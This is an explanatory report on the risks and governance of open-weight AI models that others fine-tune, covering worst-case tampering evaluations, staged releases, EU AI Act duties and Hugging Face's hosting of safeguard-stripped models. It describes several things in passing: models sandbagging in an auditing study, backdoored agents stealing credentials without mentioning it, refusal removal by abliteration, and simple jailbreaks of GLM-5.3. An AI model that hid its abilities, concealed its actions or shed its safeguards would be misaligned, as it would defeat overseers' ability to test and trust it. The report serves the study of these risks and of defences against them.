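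*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) did include clean models. A team at the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI received five models and had to identify which were sandbagging, or hiding their ability in tests. Two were sandbagging, and the other three had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, added to confuse the auditors. The auditors knew what kind of fault to look for and had a weaker model that they knew was clean. After 160 person-hours, they were right about only one of the five models, having missed one sandbagger and accused all three clean models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they were right about two.

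Five models and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Removing the fault was easier than detecting it, which is a more useful finding for a modifier. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. This worked only when the example came from the task the model was sandbagging, so it wouldn't remove an unknown behaviour on other tasks.

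### Using a model with an unknown past

A deployer that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit what one could do. The booking assistant only needs to look up free appointments and reserve them, so the deployer can block it from running commands, opening files or contacting outside addresses. The software around the model can hold the passwords so that the model never receives them. An assistant limited in this way couldn't steal credentials as the agents in *SilentCall* did, whatever its training data contained.

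The deployer also has to check what the model does, because its account of its actions may be incomplete. At ordinary settings, none of those agents mentioned the theft in its replies. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that checks each action before it runs. A small classifier screens every action, and a language model reads the conversation to decide whether the most suspicious ones fit the user's request. The monitor caught every malicious action and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. It added an average of about half a second per action. But all the malicious actions were copies of the same command, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others.

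For a narrow task, fixed rules may work better than a classifier. The firm's software could accept only bookings that have a valid date and are for the patient who is calling. For generated code, the firm can use the same review and security scans it would use for a new contractor's code.

CrowdStrike advises testing a model in the setting where it will be used, because general benchmarks aren't enough. The firm using the model could run the same tasks with and without its clients' names, locations and usual subjects, and compare the results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one for Tibet, it would need about 400 answers for each version.

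None of this helps much when the harm is a slant in what the model writes. A think tank that uses an open model to draft policy advice can't block the slant by limiting the model's permissions. It could ask another developer's model the same questions and examine the differences, but the two models may share a slant if one was trained on the other's answers.

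## What can a developer promise about a model others will change?

A developer can make a useful promise about a model that others will fine-tune if the developer specifies which changes the promise covers. It can't honestly promise that published weights will stay safe no matter how others change them.

### What a guarantee has to specify

"Our model is safe" gives a deployer nothing to check. A checkable guarantee names the exact version of the model, the configuration it runs in (system prompt, filters and tools), the changes people may make, the harm it covers, the level of risk it allows and how long it lasts. Let θ be the released weights, c the configuration and m a modification. The developer then promises that, throughout a period T,

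R_H(m(θ), c) ≤ r for every m that costs at most B

R_H is the risk of harm H, and r is the highest risk the developer allows. B is a budget that covers the money, data and expertise a modifier uses.

This promise is hard to prove because it covers every cheap modification, and a single one that pushes the risk above r refutes it. The worst result a tester finds is only a lower limit on the worst possible result.

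The budget B is easy to underestimate because people can copy weights. If a company spends $1 million improving a model's knowledge of virology and publishes the result, the next person only has to download it. B therefore has to include the spending of everyone who has modified the model along the way.

A developer can promise the most when it hosts the model and nobody else can change it. Because it controls both the model's weights and the setup it runs in, its tests apply to the system that customers use, and it can repair faults that the tests missed. It can promise to fix jailbreaks, though not to prevent them all.

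An unmodified download has the same θ, which a deployer can confirm by checking the developer's signature. The developer's tests of the model alone still apply, but the deployer now chooses c. OpenAI called its safety document for gpt-oss a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around the model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) tells businesses that they may need to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products.

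A developer can't reliably promise that a model will refuse harmful requests once anyone can fine-tune it, because removing the refusals can cost less than a dollar. The developer can then only promise that the model won't be capable enough to do significant harm, even after someone has trained it to. Evaluators look for evidence of this by attacking the model themselves before release.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

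Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined a skilled attacker who had good training software, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. This budget is far larger than in most tests of tampering.

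One study used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with harmful requests reduced refusals to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks.

For biology, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it public and internal questions on the subject. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI therefore had another of its models, o3, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

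The table gives the results of OpenAI's four biology tests. The comparison models were o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" danger level, and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
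| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get.

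OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half before the first phase of training. o4-mini, which had no such cut, did about as well on biology, so the cut seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may therefore get little quick benefit from training gpt-oss on more biology text, but they didn't try it.

The cybersecurity training had much less effect. The model trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided.

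Most of the failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and training on more hacking exercises did little to fix them. Removing refusals didn't help either, because the model had never refused these tasks. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

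OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. The results contributed to the decision to release the weights.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI invited the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as highly urgent. The changes included extra training data on faulty procedures and a new benchmark, TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that aren't available online.

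METR (2025) describes a narrow review of OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments. METR examined whether the experiments were sound, but did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication.

OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but it didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. So outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model came to those thresholds.

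The missing threshold matters because the case for safety relies heavily on laboratory troubleshooting. According to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of four earlier biology tests, but not on ProtocolQA. A reviewer recommended removing ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. TroubleshootingBench gives the safety case some independent support, since every model scored below the experts there too, but it has only 52 procedures.

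B was also narrower than it first appears. METR points out that the review excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It also excluded the case where a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the weights, which would let someone with bad intent use the retrained model without having the budget to produce it.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have found the model's maximum ability. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and they gave the model only basic tools. The study is good evidence that a capable team at OpenAI couldn't make gpt-oss much more dangerous with the methods and data it had in mid-2025, but weaker evidence that no modification within the same budget could.

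### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines faced a similar decision in July 2026 with Inkling, a model that handles text, images and audio. The company published Inkling's full weights at launch but held back those of a lighter model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). It described its assessment of both models on 31 July.

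The internal tests had three parts. The first tested what the models knew about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered direct requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and across text, images and audio. In all three, Thinking Machines found results in line with those of other open-weight models.

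Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users about topics such as self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons-related science and cybersecurity. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised when it was being tested.

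A separate fine-tuning study looked for worst-case abilities, following OpenAI's approach. It provides the most informative evidence about a model that anyone can change. Refusal tests on the released version hardly distinguish one model from another. In Thinking Machines' model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*, all nine models compared on StrongREJECT score between 98.0% and 99.8%.

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models. It also considered whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make a harmful ability easier to use without increasing the ability itself. This was sensible because benchmark scores don't measure how easy an ability is to use.

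### Why these conclusions age

Both companies relied largely on marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the new model released − risk without it

The second term depends on which other models are available at the time. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the assessment, and OpenAI found that they were competitive in biology with its fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore became stronger within a few weeks, although the model itself was no safer.

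Open-weight models' cybersecurity capabilities have advanced even faster. As of June 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 then overtook it with 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trailed the best closed ones in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

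Total risk can therefore grow even when the marginal risk of each release is small. Suppose that each new open model scores 2 points higher on a test of dangerous ability than the best one already available. No single release looks important, but ten of them raise the score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

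The first term can change too, because people find better ways to train old weights. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a timed test of developing attacks, the number of tasks completed in two hours rose from 29 to 105.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used a larger and more varied set of practice environments than before, and had AI agents build some of them. Training on OpenAI's 264 challenges had barely improved gpt-oss. The two models are too different to compare directly, and Z.ai may have spent far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined could. But by August it was clear that GLM-5.2's June score wasn't the limit of what its weights could do.

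A release assessment should give its date and list the comparison models, training methods and data it used. The developer can repeat the assessment when any of these changes substantially. An expiry date on the developer's promise limits how long others rely on old evidence, but the weights remain usable after that date.

### What a staged release can establish

Because a developer can't reverse a full release, it may widen access in steps and learn from each one. Thinking Machines describes several possible stages, none of which has to lead to the next. Selected defenders first use the model through an API to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems, and some then fine-tune it to build defensive tools. Vetted researchers may examine its internals. The public gets monitored access before the developer releases the weights, so the developer can see what kinds of misuse people attempt.

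Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on 14 August 2026 that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying an open release.

During the delay, selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

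Two weeks is long enough to run a large set of automated tests and try a few ways of fine-tuning the model for harm. This work could reveal a serious problem early enough to stop the release. The two weeks also gave partners time to start looking for flaws in their own software, though probably not to repair many of them. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and users then have to install the fix.

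Z.ai's delay was too short for much outside criticism to have any effect. OpenAI allowed 14 business days, or nearly three weeks, just for acting on reviewers' suggestions, which is longer than Z.ai's whole delay. Good behaviour by vetted partners is also weak evidence of what strangers will do with the weights.

Much of the protection Z.ai strengthened may not have survived the model's release. Its measures included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai acknowledges it can't control how people modify or use the public weights. The model's refusals were weak even without fine-tuning. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated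 tests.

The licence also requires any business that offers the model as a service and has annual revenue above $10 billion, counting its affiliates, to pass a security check by Z.ai before using the model commercially. This could give some protection to customers of the largest hosts, but it doesn't apply to small hosts or people who run the model on their own hardware.

KIberblick notes that outsiders can't judge what the two-week delay achieved. The model card reports detailed scores for finding and exploiting flaws but no results from safety tests. Z.ai could have made the delay informative by publishing beforehand which tests it would run, on which fine-tuned versions, and what score would keep the weights private. Thinking Machines says it still has to work out what evidence should justify each step and what should pause the process, and it plans to publish a more detailed framework.

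### A promise that a developer and a deployer could keep

For a willing deployer, a developer can offer something more useful than a general claim about the weights. Suppose it publishes a supported version of its model, a fine-tuning recipe, a guard model and a test suite. The booking firm agrees to these terms:

- It starts from the signed weights and trains a low-rank correction of rank 8 or less on its own appointment calls.
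- It runs the named version of the guard on every prompt and answer, with the published policy and threshold. If the guard fails to respond, the software blocks the message.
- The assistant can look up and reserve appointments but has no other tools.
- Before launch, the complete system answers 1,000 harmful requests and gives at most three harmful answers. It also has to pass separate tests on harmless questions and ordinary bookings.
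- The result lasts for six months, and the firm repeats the tests after any change.

Testing the complete system matters because the guard and the model can fail on the same requests. If the fine-tuned model answers 10% of harmful requests and the guard misses 10% of harmful answers, the combined failure rate is 1% only if the failures are independent. In the worst case, the guard misses exactly the answers the model gives, and the rate is 10%.

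If the system gives three harmful answers, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than about 0.8% of similar requests. This assumes that the test requests are a random sample of such requests and that the grader recognises harmful answers. The firm can also run the original model with the same guard on the same requests and report whether fine-tuning made the system noticeably worse. The developer can say that its recipe and guard produced this result for this firm, but it would need results from many different fine-tuning jobs to promise anything about the recipe in general.

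The test doesn't justify saying that the system resists a determined attacker. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 39% of the time:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

An attacker who learns from each failure may do better. The result also doesn't rule out a backdoor, and it doesn't apply to someone who copies the weights and runs them without the guard.

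The firm also has to report how many versions it tried. A version that really fails on 1% of requests has about a 1% chance of passing this test. If the firm trains ten such versions and launches any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is nearly 10%, assuming their results are independent. To avoid this increase, the firm could choose a version using one set of questions and then test only that version on a second, unused set. The developer should also keep some questions private, because a firm that trained on the published ones could pass without making its assistant any safer.

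Further fine-tuning, merging in another model, compressing the weights or moving to a new base version voids the test result at once. So does turning off the guard, changing its policy or threshold, or letting messages through unchecked when it is slow. Giving the assistant a new tool, such as access to patients' email, also voids the result, because a harmful answer could then become a harmful action. A clinic that starts serving patients in another language needs new tests too, even if the model hasn't changed.

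The promise can also fail when the firm has changed nothing. If someone publishes a prompt that reliably defeats the guard, the old test result no longer describes the risk from people who have read the prompt. The developer then has to tell the firm to install a new guard and test again. To do that, the developer needs to know who is relying on the promise, so the firm would have to register, which nobody has to do to download the weights.

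## Who is responsible after a third party changes the model?

Under European law, a company that fine-tunes an open model is usually responsible for the product it sells, while the original developer remains responsible for the original model. American state laws on advanced AI barely apply to those who modify a model. Neither set of laws clearly requires anyone to deal with a model after a third party has removed its safeguards and uploaded it.

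### A US firm, a Chinese model and European customers

Suppose the booking-assistant firm is American, fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model on its appointment calls, and starts selling the assistant to dental clinics in Germany. The EU's AI Act applies to the firm because Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

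The Act has separate rules for models and systems. The system here is the whole assistant, including the booking software and any filters, and the firm is its provider. The Chinese developer is normally the provider of the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, even when the download is free, and treat the uploader rather than the repository as the provider.

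A clause in the licence can reverse this. If the developer has clearly excluded distribution and use in the EU, the Commission treats whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there as the model's provider. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models contain such an exclusion. A firm that overlooked the exclusion and sold a product built on one of these models in the EU would breach the licence. It would also have to give European regulators a summary of the model's training data, which it has never seen.

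### When fine-tuning makes a firm the provider

The AI Act doesn't specify how much someone has to change a model before becoming its provider. The Commission says the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose). As a rough test, it asks whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

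The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, and a firm with 10 million tokens of appointment calls, that gives:

original training: 6 × 30 billion × 30 trillion = 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations

one third of that: 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

fine-tuning: 6 × 30 billion × 10 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

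The threshold is a million times the compute the firm used, so the firm would have to train on 10 trillion tokens to reach it. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. Even the lower of these is more than 18,000 times what the firm used.

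The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the test mainly forward-looking. But Cursor's Composer 2 may already exceed it. Cursor said that only a quarter of the model's total computing went into the Kimi base. If so, and if Cursor and the Commission count computing in the same way, Cursor's own training used three times as much computing as the base, or nine times the threshold.

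The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is, though. The attack by Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with ten examples, and no compute threshold of this kind would catch it. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle still decide that a modification using little compute had significantly changed a very capable model's systemic risk. But it justifies putting duties on those who use a lot of compute to modify a model partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee what they will do, which suggests that it expects developers to foresee changes that take little compute.

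When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the European Commission decides case by case who counts as the modifier, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The Commission's guidelines describe how it will enforce the AI Act, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What the open-source exemption covers

A free and open-source licence excuses a model's provider from some duties but not others. The table compares three kinds of provider.

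| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk, open or closed | Modifier above the threshold that sells its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required | Required, for the modification |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required | Required, for the modification |
| Representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required | Required |
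| Copyright policy | Required | Required | Required, for the new data |
| Public summary of training data | Required | Required | Required, for the new data |
| Evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents | Not required | Required | Required if the original model had systemic risk |

The second row matters most to the booking firm. A closed model's provider has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies that build on it, but the developer of a smaller open model is exempt, on the reasoning that public weights, architecture and usage information already make a model transparent. The European Commission accepts that this information may not reveal much about training data, so the copyright policy and the summary remain compulsory.

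A model loses the exemption if it has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model also loses the exemption if the developer charges for access or the licence restricts use too much. The Commission's examples of excessive restrictions include research-only licences and extra conditions above a certain number of users. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms based on objective criteria, and developers may verify who downloads a model as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin.

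Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security check of hosts with over $10 billion in revenue, and it is unclear whether the exemption allows this. The requirement's stated purpose is safety, but revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous a use is, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as a forbidden restriction based on company size. If GLM-5.3 has systemic risk, the exemption wouldn't apply regardless of the licence.

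If an open model has systemic risk, its developer must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, including while it is in use. The developer can't change copies that others hold, so most of the useful work has to happen before release.

### What the training-data summary contains

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these summaries describes a compulsory template with three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the types of data and their approximate size. The second lists the data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped text, the provider names its crawlers, the collection period and the top 10% of web domains. Small companies name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The third part covers data processing, such as respect for copyright and removal of illegal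 content.

The European Commission's (2025) template also has a "model dependencies" field, where a provider that has modified an existing model names the original. The provider then summarises only its own data and refers to the original model's summary. If every modifier filed a summary, a buyer could follow these references back to the first model without the lineage tests described earlier. But nearly all modifiers fall below the threshold and don't have to file anything.

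The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is a completed version of the Commission's template, for the open model Apertus. The booking firm can learn from such a summary whether a model was trained on customers' conversations, and the entry for synthetic data may reveal distillation. The Commission wrote the template mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, not to answer safety questions, and it lets providers give less detail where trade secrets are at stake. A list of domains doesn't show whether the developer removed virology protocols from the pages it collected, or whether someone planted 250 poisoned documents among them.

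Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary, so many of the older open models that people still fine-tune don't need to have one yet. These providers may also leave gaps in the summary if they explain why the information is missing.

### What Europe can enforce after the 2026 amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

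Those duties have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. The booking firm could use this channel to complain about a missing data summary.

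Enforcing the EU AI Act may not help much with a Chinese open model. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A small open-source developer with no European revenue or representative has little reason to fear a fine, and an order to withdraw its model wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

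The firm itself now has to make sure callers know they are talking to a machine. A national authority will supervise its assistant. Except for systems on very large online platforms, the AI Office has exclusive charge of such a system only when the same corporate group made both the system and the model. National supervision has been slow to start. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

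If the assistant starts deciding which callers need emergency treatment, it would probably become a high-risk system. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of such a system, here the firm, to have a written agreement with the model's supplier that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs. The article exempts publishers of free tools other than general-purpose models. It is hard to see how the firm could get an agreement from a supplier that has never heard of it. If the Chinese developer ignores its emails, the firm's realistic choice is to use a different model.

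The Omnibus also added a ban, effective from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by designing a system for that purpose, or by selling, without reasonable safeguards, a system that produces such images predictably and without "significant technical modification". The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, and filtering prompts and outputs. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, and the regulation specifically mentions open-source releases.

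Nobody has settled whether abliteration counts as a significant modification. Running it takes very little skill, although inventing it took more. If regulators decide that it isn't significant, developers of open image models may have to make their safeguards resist it. Because the ban applies to systems, someone who uploads only a file of weights might argue that it doesn't cover them.

Compensation for injured people falls under another law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as if it were the maker. Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A patient harmed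 by the booking assistant would therefore have a much easier claim against the firm than against the developer in China. This gives the firm a financial reason to test its model even where the AI Act doesn't require testing.

### What American and Chinese rules require

Three American states have laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold for systemic risk. The total includes computing the developer uses for later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

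New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties from the start of 2027 and requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

None of these laws is likely to apply to the booking firm. California's law covers only developers that used the required amount of computing themselves, so it doesn't cover a firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a tiny fraction of that amount. The revenue limit also exempts a laboratory with modest sales from the heaviest duties, even if it publishes very capable weights, although its model may spread more widely than one from a company that has to comply.

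The federal government offers only voluntary guidance on this point. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidelines on the misuse of foundation models in 2024 and revised them in January 2025. They advise developers to assess the potential for misuse before release, keeping in mind that there are very few ways to recall weights afterwards.

Some members of Congress want more, at least for Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of these models. The chairs found that the models are already widely used, that much of this use is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. They compare the situation to that of Huawei equipment, which American carriers kept buying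 after a congressional warning in 2012 and which Congress later paid to remove.

The investigation used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, as case studies. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that all three briefed the lawmakers on how they used the models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on computers in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. This avoids some risks, since no customer data has to go to China, but it also means that neither company has a supplier obliged to warn it about problems or fix them.

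The chairs recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, finding out where they are already running, and building up American alternatives. These recommendations are not binding. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, which is much milder than a ban.

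China regulates public services more tightly than published weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, some of which need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. A developer that only posts weights for foreigners to download isn't offering such a service. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, but the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and simplifies licensing for other open-source exports. The draft wouldn't make the Chinese developer responsible for what the booking firm does.

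### Licences and terms of use

Developers can try to use a licence to set responsibilities that the law does not. Some licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, require little beyond keeping the copyright notice. Others prohibit certain uses, and may require anyone who modifies the model to impose the same restrictions on their own users.

Enforcing the list of use restrictions requires discovering a breach, which is hard when the model runs on private computers or in a product with another name. Lineage tests can show which model someone used, but not what they used it for.

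To enforce a model's license, the developer has to find the person who violated it and a court with jurisdiction over them. The legal basis for enforcement is also uncertain. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright may not protect model weights, because a training process produces them rather than a human author. Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract law, which works poorly against someone who got the weights from a third party and never agreed to the license.

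Winning a lawsuit over a licence breach might not achieve much either. A court can award damages, but the developer of a free model has usually lost no money when a fraudster misuses it. A court can also order a known company to stop, so licences have some force against companies. They mostly bind people who were unlikely to do serious harm on purpose, such as those running a hospital or a large hosting company. These organisations have lawyers, assets and reputations to protect, and will probably obey terms that a criminal would ignore.

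### What Hugging Face allows

A repository can stop distributing a file, which a licence can't do. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which indicate that someone has removed their safeguards.

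That figure is only a rough guide to the number of dangerous models. It depends on tags that uploaders choose, so it misses stripped models that aren't labeled as such. It also probably includes several copies of the same model at different levels of compression, as well as small models that couldn't help much with an attack. And a model without refusals doesn't necessarily break the policy, which concerns what a model is designed for.

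In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had uploaded with the words "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Audnai still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site when Stokel-Walker wrote in November. Users had to accept conditions to get the files. In Audnai's own tests, that model refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

A GLM-5.3 derivative from another uploader also remained on Hugging Face. Its makers described it on its page as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested its ability to produce working ransomware and keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. By that description, the model seems to fall squarely within the ban on models designed to generate malicious code. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it removed one model and left others.

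People who make tools that strip safeguards reject the idea that the result is a weapon. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool called Heretic, calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that removing it just turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports his claim that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody seems to have measured this, and download counts don't record what people do with a model.

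Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities and that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves. He is more concerned about finished models being offered to everyone on the largest public site. Taking them down won't stop someone who can run Heretic, but it may stop people who only know how to download a model.

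### Where nobody has both the duty and the ability to act

The stripped versions of GLM-5.3 show the widest gap. The uploader could delete the files but did far too little training to become a provider under the Commission's test, and may be known only by a username. Z.ai may have had to assess the risk before release, but it can't recall its weights. Hugging Face can remove an upload within minutes, but the AI Act doesn't treat it as the provider. Other laws require platforms to deal with reported illegal content, but a model isn't generally illegal just because it answers every question. In practice, Hugging Face decides whether to remove the model under its own policy, which it can apply as strictly as it likes.

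Faults discovered after release are another problem. If Alibaba learned of a backdoor in an old Qwen model, it couldn't contact the companies that use the model, because it has no list of them. Car makers can run recalls because someone records who owns each car, but none of the laws described here requires modifiers to register or developers to keep a list of the companies that use their models.

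Another problem is that the booking firm may have to compensate a patient for a fault the model learned from training data that only the developer can inspect.

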